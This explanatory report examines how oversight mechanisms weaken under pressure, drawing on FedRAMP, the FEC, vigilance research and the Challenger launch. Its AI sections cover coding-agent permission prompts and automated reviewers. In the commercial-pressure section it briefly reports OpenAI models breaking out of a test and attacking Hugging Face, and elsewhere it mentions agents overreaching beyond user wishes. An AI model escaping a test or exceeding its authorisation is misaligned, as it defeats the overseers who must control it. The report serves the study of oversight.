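# Why Oversight Weakens Under Repeated Pressure, and How to Test for It

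## What is a corrective mechanism, and when has it eroded?

A corrective mechanism is an arrangement, such as a review, an override power or an audit, that lets someone catch a bad decision and stop or reverse it. Governments and companies set up these mechanisms, but commercial, political and organisational pressure can weaken them over years of use, sometimes without anybody changing the rules. The weakening is hard to see from outside because the meetings, forms and reports continue.

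The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, is the American government's security review for cloud services. In April 2020 it received GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed what followed from internal memos and minutes and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how Microsoft encrypts data as it moves between servers. Microsoft said no standard existed for such drawings and sent other material. The reviewers never got the detail they wanted, even for the email service they had picked as a first test. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft to start over if it still wanted authorisation.

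Microsoft looked for support among officials. At a meeting that December, the chief information officer of the Justice Department, which had been using GCC High since 2020, sat on Microsoft's side of the table and criticised FedRAMP's work. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team got through two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway, on 26 December 2024, with a cover report on the product's deficiencies. The team reasoned that refusing authorisation would affect the agencies already using it.

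Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that its products meet the requirements. Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP, which has since lost much of its staff and budget, is now little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, its parent agency, says the programme's oversight has become stronger. Whoever is right about the programme as a whole, the GCC High reviewers did most of what reviewers should do. They knew what they were looking for, saw that it was missing and said so. A second team reached the same view, but the product was still approved.

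### Reviews, overrides and audits

A review examines a decision before it becomes final, and the reviewer can block it or send it back. An override is the power to set aside a decision made by another person or a machine. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in software built on language models, defines an override as a formal right to refuse, change or replace an output. An audit is a check on whether practice matched the rules, usually done after the fact by someone who did not do the work. Auditors can rarely stop anything themselves, so an audit corrects a decision only if someone with authority acts on the findings.

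All of these exist in artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety framework is a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies have published one since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear.

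Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks and recommends safeguards, which leadership can approve or reject. The board can override leadership's decision. Stelling and colleagues point out that leadership can also decide without the advisory group. Even so, OpenAI does sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

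Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims, and they come closest to auditors. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier systems on a voluntary basis (KBC, *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*).

### Where the pressure comes from

Commercial pressure comes from revenue, release dates and competitors. In 2026, months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns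 seriously and has internal channels for them. The account warrants some caution because it relies on unnamed employees and on messages seen by the Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Political pressure comes from people with power over a mechanism's members, budget or mandate. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It has not had four since the spring of 2025. President Trump removed one commissioner, who disputes that the removal was legal, and others resigned, one of them to work for the vice president. The president nominated two replacements in February 2026, but by October the Senate had held no hearing on either. Staff still accept complaints. CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that the commission has resolved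 no enforcement case since May 2025, compared with 180 in the previous twelve months, and that its backlog doubled in a year from 154 to 307. UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reports that by the nineteenth month without a quorum, 95 waiting cases were nearing the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court. Political pressure may not explain all of this. Commissioners also leave for ordinary reasons, and a former commission lawyer says in NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* (2025) that this was the third such gap in a decade.

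Workload alone is enough to create organisational pressure, even when nobody has a stake in the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for cases where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, act faster than people can check them. Approval requests pile up, and reviewers tire and start approving by reflex. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe another source of pressure, productivity targets that reward staff for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

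Real cases mix these. Microsoft complained that the delay was keeping GCC High from the market, while the Justice Department had installed the product and could not easily back out. For a time, though, political pressure favored oversight. In the summer of 2023, after Chinese hackers had broken into a related Microsoft service, a White House official indicated to FedRAMP's interim director that the White House supported him in standing firm.

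### Erosion, adaptation and weakness from the start

Erosion is a decline in how often a corrective mechanism corrects the faults it is meant to correct. Showing erosion requires two measurements, taken at different times against the same standard, but much of the writing on weak oversight offers only one.

Green (2022), as summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally cannot perform the functions those policies assign to them. If reviewers could never do the job, their oversight has not eroded. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve AI frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18% and the best score 34%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.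 The scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Taken at face value, they show mechanisms that were weak from the start, which is a different problem from erosion and needs a different remedy.

FedRAMP is a less clear case of erosion than it first appears. Around 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency reviews feeding into the programme were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP authorised many of those packages with details missing. Its reviewers began to look harder only afterwards. FedRAMP may therefore have departed from its usual practice when it resisted Microsoft, then returned to it when it granted the authorisation.

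Adaptation is a change in a rule or its use that new knowledge justifies. Even a looser rule can be an adaptation rather than erosion. The GCC High review seems to contain an example. The second team set aside the argument about diagrams, which had made no progress in three years, and tried to examine other evidence on the same question, which seems sensible. The later decision to authorise the product doesn't fit the definition, because the new method had led to the same doubts and FedRAMP had learned nothing that made the product look safer. One can defend the decision as the lesser evil, given how many agencies already depended on GCC High, but that means accepting an unanswered security question.

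Outsiders usually have much less information. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to having outside testers try its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give such testers unredacted copies of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. They also acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening what it does internally. Without a change log, they add, an observer can hardly tell adaptation from weakening. Anthropic gave extensive public reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such reasons let outsiders check whether the company has learned something about the risk, though giving them does not make a change adaptation. An unchanged text is not reassuring either, because an organisation can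 maintain a formal structure that is disconnected from its practice, which sociologists call decoupling.

### The steps of correction

Before a mechanism can correct anything, a standard has to say what counts as a fault. Then someone detects the fault, someone raises it, and someone with authority upholds the objection. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of truly faulty cases that the reviewer recognises as faulty. Let *r* be the share of those that the reviewer raises, and *u* the share of raised objections that the person in charge upholds. Then

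correction rate = *d* × *r* × *u*

If reviewers detect 80% of faults and raise 90% of those they detect, and superiors uphold 90% of those raised, the mechanism corrects 65% of all faults (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each of these rates falls by a fifth, it corrects only 33% (0.64 × 0.72 × 0.72), about half as many as before. Someone who studied any single step would have found only a modest decline.

This accounting is specific to this report. It is useful for sorting evidence but is not an established measure. The closest published model is the loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which an overseer monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. They list authority and willingness among the conditions for intervening. Multiplying the shares gives an exact result because each share is calculated only from the cases that passed the previous step. The steps can still affect one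 another, since a reviewer whose objections keep failing will probably raise fewer of them.

The chain broke at different points in the cases above. At the election commission *u* is zero, so the correction rate is zero however many complaints arrive. In the GCC High review, the reviewers detected and raised the problem, and in October 2023 the interim director upheld their objection by ending the process. But the next director reopened the review, and the new team, despite the same doubts, settled for an authorisation with conditions. Raising can also fail, and this is harder to notice. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms working for Microsoft had admitted privately that they could not get the information for a proper assessment, although they recommended the product. One of the firms denies this and the other did not respond. People outside an organisation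 may also keep silent because they do not know the complaints procedure or fear the consequences, which is why *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals.

An objection counts as upheld only if it changes what happens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a software review that records a rejection but doesn't stop the program from running. FedRAMP's rules similarly let agencies deploy GCC High while it was under review. By the end of the review, that deployment had become the main argument for approving it.

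The formula has no term for the standard because the standard determines which cases the other terms count. If someone loosens it, fewer cases qualify as faulty, and the correction rate can hold steady or even rise. A 2024 White House memorandum required FedRAMP to be able to analyse and validate cloud providers' security claims. The General Services Administration has since told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. By that narrower standard, the GCC High authorisation looks almost like a success, because its cover report lists the deficiencies. Anyone looking for erosion has to keep measuring against the old standard, unless there is a good case that the new one is adaptation.

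### Why a falling objection rate proves little

Organisations rarely know how many faults they missed. What they can count is objections. The objection rate is the share of all reviewed cases that the reviewer blocks or flags, rightly or wrongly. It depends on prevalence *p* (the share of all reviewed cases that are truly faulty), on the detection rate *d*, and on the false alarm rate *f* (the share of sound cases that the reviewer objects to). For a reviewer who raises everything that looks wrong,

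objection rate = *p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Suppose that 2% of cases are faulty, that the reviewer detects 80% of those, and that the reviewer also objects to 2% of the sound ones. The objection rate is then 3.6%. Now let it fall, once because the reviewer has become half as good at detection, and once because the world has become safer and only half as many cases are faulty. Per 10,000 cases:

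| | At the start | Detection halves | Prevalence halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Faults caught | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 196 | 196 | 198 |
| Objection rate | 3.56% | 2.76% | 2.78% |
| Faults missed | 40 | 120 | 20 |

The two records are almost the same, but the failing reviewer lets through six times as many faults as the reviewer in the safer world. The extremes are no easier to tell apart, since a reviewer who catches nothing would object to 1.96% of cases and one with no faults left to catch would object to 2%.

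A steady objection rate can also hide erosion. If detection halves while the false alarm rate rises from 2% to just over 2.8%, the objection rate stays at 3.6%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that a high rate isn't good in itself either. It recommends looking at the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spend, and reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

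One way to tell the two scenarios apart is to have a second examiner recheck cases that passed. In 1,000 of those, an examiner who missed nothing would expect to find about twelve faults if detection had halved and about two if prevalence had halved. Rechecking the objections would not help, because 80 of them are right in both scenarios. The other way is to measure detection directly with planted cases, which are known faults placed among the real cases.

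## Why do reviewers catch less the more they review?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied why people miss things they are watching for. They have found several mechanisms that lower a reviewer's detection rate, none of which requires bad faith or pressure from above. The mechanisms often occur together, but a rest that fixes one may not help with another.

### Four ways to miss a fault

Habituation is reduced attention to a prompt or signal after many repetitions without consequence. For example, an AI coding agent writes and runs code, and asks a developer for permission before certain actions. The developer reads the first few requests, finds them harmless and approves them. After a few dozen, the developer sees the requests as an obstacle to the work and clicks before reading them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful and clicking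 through familiar prompts. Habituation depends on the number of repetitions rather than hours worked, so a night's sleep may not undo it.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect signals as they spend longer watching for them. Norman Mackworth measured it for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. In experiments published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours. Twelve times each half-hour the pointer made a double step, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

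Even people who aren't tired miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything learn to stop searching sooner and become more willing to dismiss an ambiguous shape as harmless.

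The previous section let prevalence and detection vary separately, but the prevalence effect means that the detection rate tends to fall as faults become rarer. At Wolfe's rates, searchers going through 10,000 images would miss 350 of 5,000 tools at 50% prevalence and 30 of 100 at 1%. Each tool is much more likely to be missed at the lower prevalence, but far fewer are missed in total. A drop in prevalence can therefore cause erosion in the strict sense while improving the overall result.

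Another cause is automation complacency, in which reviewers check a machine less closely because it usually works, and turn their attention to something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four fifths. The problem disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task, so complacency seems to require competing work. This matters for AI agents because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the person approving an agent's actions is usually also trying to get a job done with it.

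### Does skill go too?

Reviewers who no longer do the underlying work may eventually fail to recognise a fault even when looking at it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared to take over. Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". That is a strong claim, and few studies have measured skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

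The study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy. The researchers counted how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when they worked without the system. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

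The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the centres could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the endoscopists busier. The Polish researchers, in remarks quoted by The Hospitalist, said that the decline was steeper at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which they read as a sign that even skilled people are vulnerable. But the centres with the highest starting rates would also fall the most by chance alone, because some of them had started high by luck.

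Even if the AI caused the decline, the clinicians may not have lost skill. Scientific American reports that the researchers think constant exposure to it makes clinicians less motivated and less focused. That would be closer to complacency carrying over into the procedures done with the AI off.

A Norwegian trial lends this some support. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced endoscopists, that share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced endoscopists found more with the AI and had no significant gain or loss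 afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues stress that they tested people after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it in other procedures, so the Polish effect may be real but temporary.

Both results are consistent with a moderate loss, although the two teams counted different things. In the Norwegian study, experienced endoscopists' odds of a find after exposure were an estimated 0.93 times their odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the estimate was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Loss of skill among reviewers remains plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for failures of attention.

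### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of AI oversight, a study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an environment set up for the study, and approved or refused the agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

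The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% resembles erosion, but the 17% matters more, because most of the failure was there before the session had time to wear anyone down. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the beginning, they would still have missed five dangerous commands in six. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work, or people may never have read this prompt at all.

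The cause of the decline is hard to identify. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point. If it did not, the testers who met it after 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by approving everything quickly and so getting through more prompts. Random placement would rule out this explanation but would not show which mechanism caused the decline. By the fiftieth prompt a tester has seen many repetitions, has been working for some time, has met no real danger and has watched the agent behave well, so all four mechanisms could be operating.

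The setting was also artificial, which could have made the testers either more or less careful than developers at work. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, but the testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more closely. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 refusals may have been luck. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing human approval with an automated reviewer, which lets its product work longer without interruption.

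Independent comment has been surprisingly mild. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the finding about people in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a note on Anthropic's article. He writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" but doubts the automated replacement. He does not examine how the vendor ran the experiment, and someone with no commercial interest in the result still needs to repeat it.

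Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the experiment but could not have replaced it. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but a good reviewer would also approve nearly everything when faults are rare. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The users, the agent and the kinds of prompts may all have changed in between, so the increase doesn't establish that reviewers became less careful.

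Plans are a more useful comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so the same people, using the same product, evidently can push back. Part of the gap arises because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one that is clumsy but not dangerous. Plans are also easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that permission prompts typically show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A short, routine-looking line can start a script whose contents the user has never seen. Even an alert reviewer would struggle to judge such a request, so some of what looks like inattention is probably due to missing information.

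### Thousands of alerts a year

Clinicians have dealt with repeated prompts for much longer than programmers have. Their record systems warn them about drug interactions and remind them of vaccinations and tests, and they dismiss most of these messages. Hospitals call this problem alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examines whether it comes from overload, meaning too many messages of too little value, or from habituation to the same message over time, which the paper calls desensitisation.

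In one study, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each reminder for every additional reminder they received per patient visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance rates.

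To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders month by month. If clinicians had been getting used to them, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed that pattern, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

This is evidence against the idea that repetition alone wears people down, but it doesn't refute it. Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians already received thousands of messages a year, so they may have stopped paying attention before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial by Embi and Leonard (2012) in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Still, the better-supported conclusion from the clinic is that people tune out messages that contain nothing new. Hospital staff interviewed for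 *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* gave similar reasons, complaining of alerts that didn't concern their role or that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart, which is when most of the reminders in Ancker's study appeared.

How often clinicians accept reminders also doesn't measure how well they detect problems. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed its repeats 88% of the time, which may have been negligent or correct. Ancker and colleagues had no information on whether the dismissals were appropriate, but say that many such dismissals are.

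### Habit or justified trust?

Perhaps reviewers look less because they have learned that there is little to find. Someone who has approved a thousand harmless commands has real evidence about the next one. Suppose that reading a command properly takes ten seconds, that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a dangerous one destroys eight hours of work. Approving a command unread then loses just under three seconds of work on average, so reading it isn't worth the time. If the dangerous command destroys 1,000 hours of work, the average loss rises to six minutes, and approving without reading is reckless. These numbers are invented, but in general whether reading is worthwhile depends on the stakes. A reviewer who rightly trusts an agent with small tasks can therefore be wrong to trust it with a production database.

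Some evidence supports this more charitable reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started monitoring the work as a whole. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Code review has the same ambiguity. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that the approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% among 400 repeat reviewers, which they attribute mainly to habit.

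Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They also suggest watching whether a reviewer's rate of disagreement declines, but that rate, like any objection rate, could decline under either reading.

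Justified trust and habit would differ in where the reviewer's remaining attention goes. A reviewer with justified trust should still stop at a plainly dangerous command, and should start reading again when the agent is new or has begun to make mistakes, while a reviewer acting from habit would approve the dangerous command along with the rest. By this test, Anthropic's result suggests habit, since the planted command was clearly dangerous and the catch rate was lowest among people who had seen the most prompts. But the testers had nothing to lose, so the result doesn't settle the matter. The clinical evidence is more mixed. Ancker and colleagues mention a small chart review in which experts judged whether clinicians had been wrong to dismiss drug warnings. The only factor associated with wrong dismissals was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time, which is hard to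 explain as well-placed trust.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out an experiment that would do better. They consider people who make decisions with an algorithm's advice, and they split the effect of the advice on the quality of decisions at a given moment into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

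The immediate effect is the difference between people getting the advice for the first time and people who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had it all along and the first-timers. A positive habituation effect means experience has taught people when to rely on the algorithm, while a negative one means they have come to follow it blindly or ignore it. To estimate both effects, researchers must start the advice at a randomly chosen time for each person. If they also withdraw it at random times, they can measure loss of skill by comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it.

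To apply this to permission prompts, a study would have some testers work as long as the others but see their first prompt late. If they catch more than colleagues who have answered prompts from the start, the decline comes from the repeated prompts rather than the hours worked. Researchers rarely run studies like this. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt in any way with behaviour that changes over repeated use. They add that finding a negative effect would not show why it occurs, and recommend interviewing the participants afterwards.

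### Fewer prompts, rested reviewers, automated ones

The right remedy depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What drives it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repetitions without consequence | Fewer prompts, or less uniform ones |
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Prevalence effect | Rarity of faults | Removing sound cases, adding known faults |
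| Automation complacency | A reliable machine and competing work | Reviewers with no other task |
| Loss of skill | Long disuse | Regular work without the machine |

Cutting the number of prompts has the most support. Ancker and colleagues recommend removing repeated alerts for the same patient, and cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Coding agents can be run in a sandbox, an enclosed area where they may act freely because they can do little harm outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut prompts by 84%. If 10 prompts in 10,000 are dangerous and the sandbox removes only harmless ones, the reviewer sees 10 dangerous prompts in 1,600. Dangerous prompts are then about six times as common, but at 0.6% they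 are still rarer than the targets in the hardest condition described above from Wolfe's experiment.

If developers of these tools do not reduce the number of permission prompts, users will do so themselves, less carefully. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts turned off, and that almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Most of those rules are broad enough to allow nearly any command.

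If users see fewer prompts, each one can cover a bigger decision. A user can approve a whole plan, or review a finished batch of changes, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume it will.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation, enforced breaks and regular practice without AI. They draw these proposals from other fields and have not tested them on people who oversee agents. Rotation should help with tiredness but not with the rarity of faults, because the next person on shift sees equally few. Planted cases, which airport security already uses, address rarity directly. Mitchell and colleagues caution that any such monitoring of reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer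 could use for other purposes.

The remaining option is to replace the human reviewer. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On the commands its testers saw, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it let through, and both missed the remaining 110. Having a tester also review the commands that auto mode let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

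An automated reviewer does not get bored, but it can be wrong, so its error rate has to be measured. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The article concludes that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the August announcement still recommends it for important changes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

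Anthropic has done much of the checking itself so far. It compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those using auto mode, against 6.3% of those with manual approval. An AI model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer on synthetic attacks. After Anthropic made improvements, Apollo tested it again, using a set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Willison, who notes that auto mode let through 11% of the testers' dangerous commands, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims before he relies on them.

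People cannot easily do this checking by rereading the actions the machine approved. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous and the machine stops nine of them, someone who rechecks 1,000 of the approved actions will probably find nothing, and people search worst when what they are looking for is this rare. Testing the machine on known dangerous actions, prepared by someone other than the developer, avoids this problem as long as someone keeps making new ones.

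## How do organisations come to accept what their rules forbade?

A reviewer can recognise a fault every time and still let it pass if the organisation has stopped treating it as a fault. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because no disaster has followed. Her book, first published in 1996, reconstructs how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute later, and all seven people on board died.

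### How burned seals became acceptable

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments, and two rubber O-rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint between segments. Nobody expected hot gas to reach either ring, and NASA's rules required a system like this to survive the failure of one part. But a test in 1977 showed that pressure at ignition forced the joint open, which could leave the backup useless. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called keeping the design "unacceptable", according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, doubted that the effect mattered, and the shuttle first flew in April 1981 with the design unchanged.

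| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Did not report it to the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | The backup could fail once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged two more primary rings | Accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
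| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |

Most of these decisions had a technical argument behind them. In 1984, for example, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The ring that failed in April 1985, from a nozzle joint at the base of the rocket, had lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation assumed the ring sealed in the first place, and that a leak test at too low a pressure could miss a ring that didn't. NASA therefore ran later tests at a higher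 pressure.

The leak test contributed to the problem by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and higher pressure made more holes. As NASA raised the pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew of the connection but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

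### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers had tested how well an O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it, as it does at ignition. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. On the evening of 27 January, the engineers recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the joints had flown.

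Testimony to the Presidential Commission describes what followed. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, and he could not. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then left the line for about half an hour. During that time, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. Lund testified that contractors normally had to show they were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

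The flight records contained better evidence about the cold than the two damaged flights under debate, but the pattern is clear only when one also counts the flights without damage. According to the Commission's table of flights, heat or gas had reached a ring between booster segments on all four flights whose joints were below 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered.

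### Structural secrecy

The Commission put much of the blame on managers who had not passed information upwards. Vaughan argues in a later essay, *System Effects*, that this explanation misses how the danger came to look ordinary. A damaged flight was often followed by an undamaged one, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. The cold of January 1985 seemed too unusual to recur. By the end of that year heat or gas had reached a ring on eight of nine flights, and engineers had come to expect damage. NASA also had to keep to a schedule to protect its congressional funding. It would stop flights for an obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of a problem the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

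Several layers of review should have caught this. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem from overseers even if nobody conceals it. In NASA's four-level Flight Readiness Review, engineers were supposed to challenge each other's work, but the upper levels relied on analysis from the project groups whose judgement they were reviewing. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited rarely.

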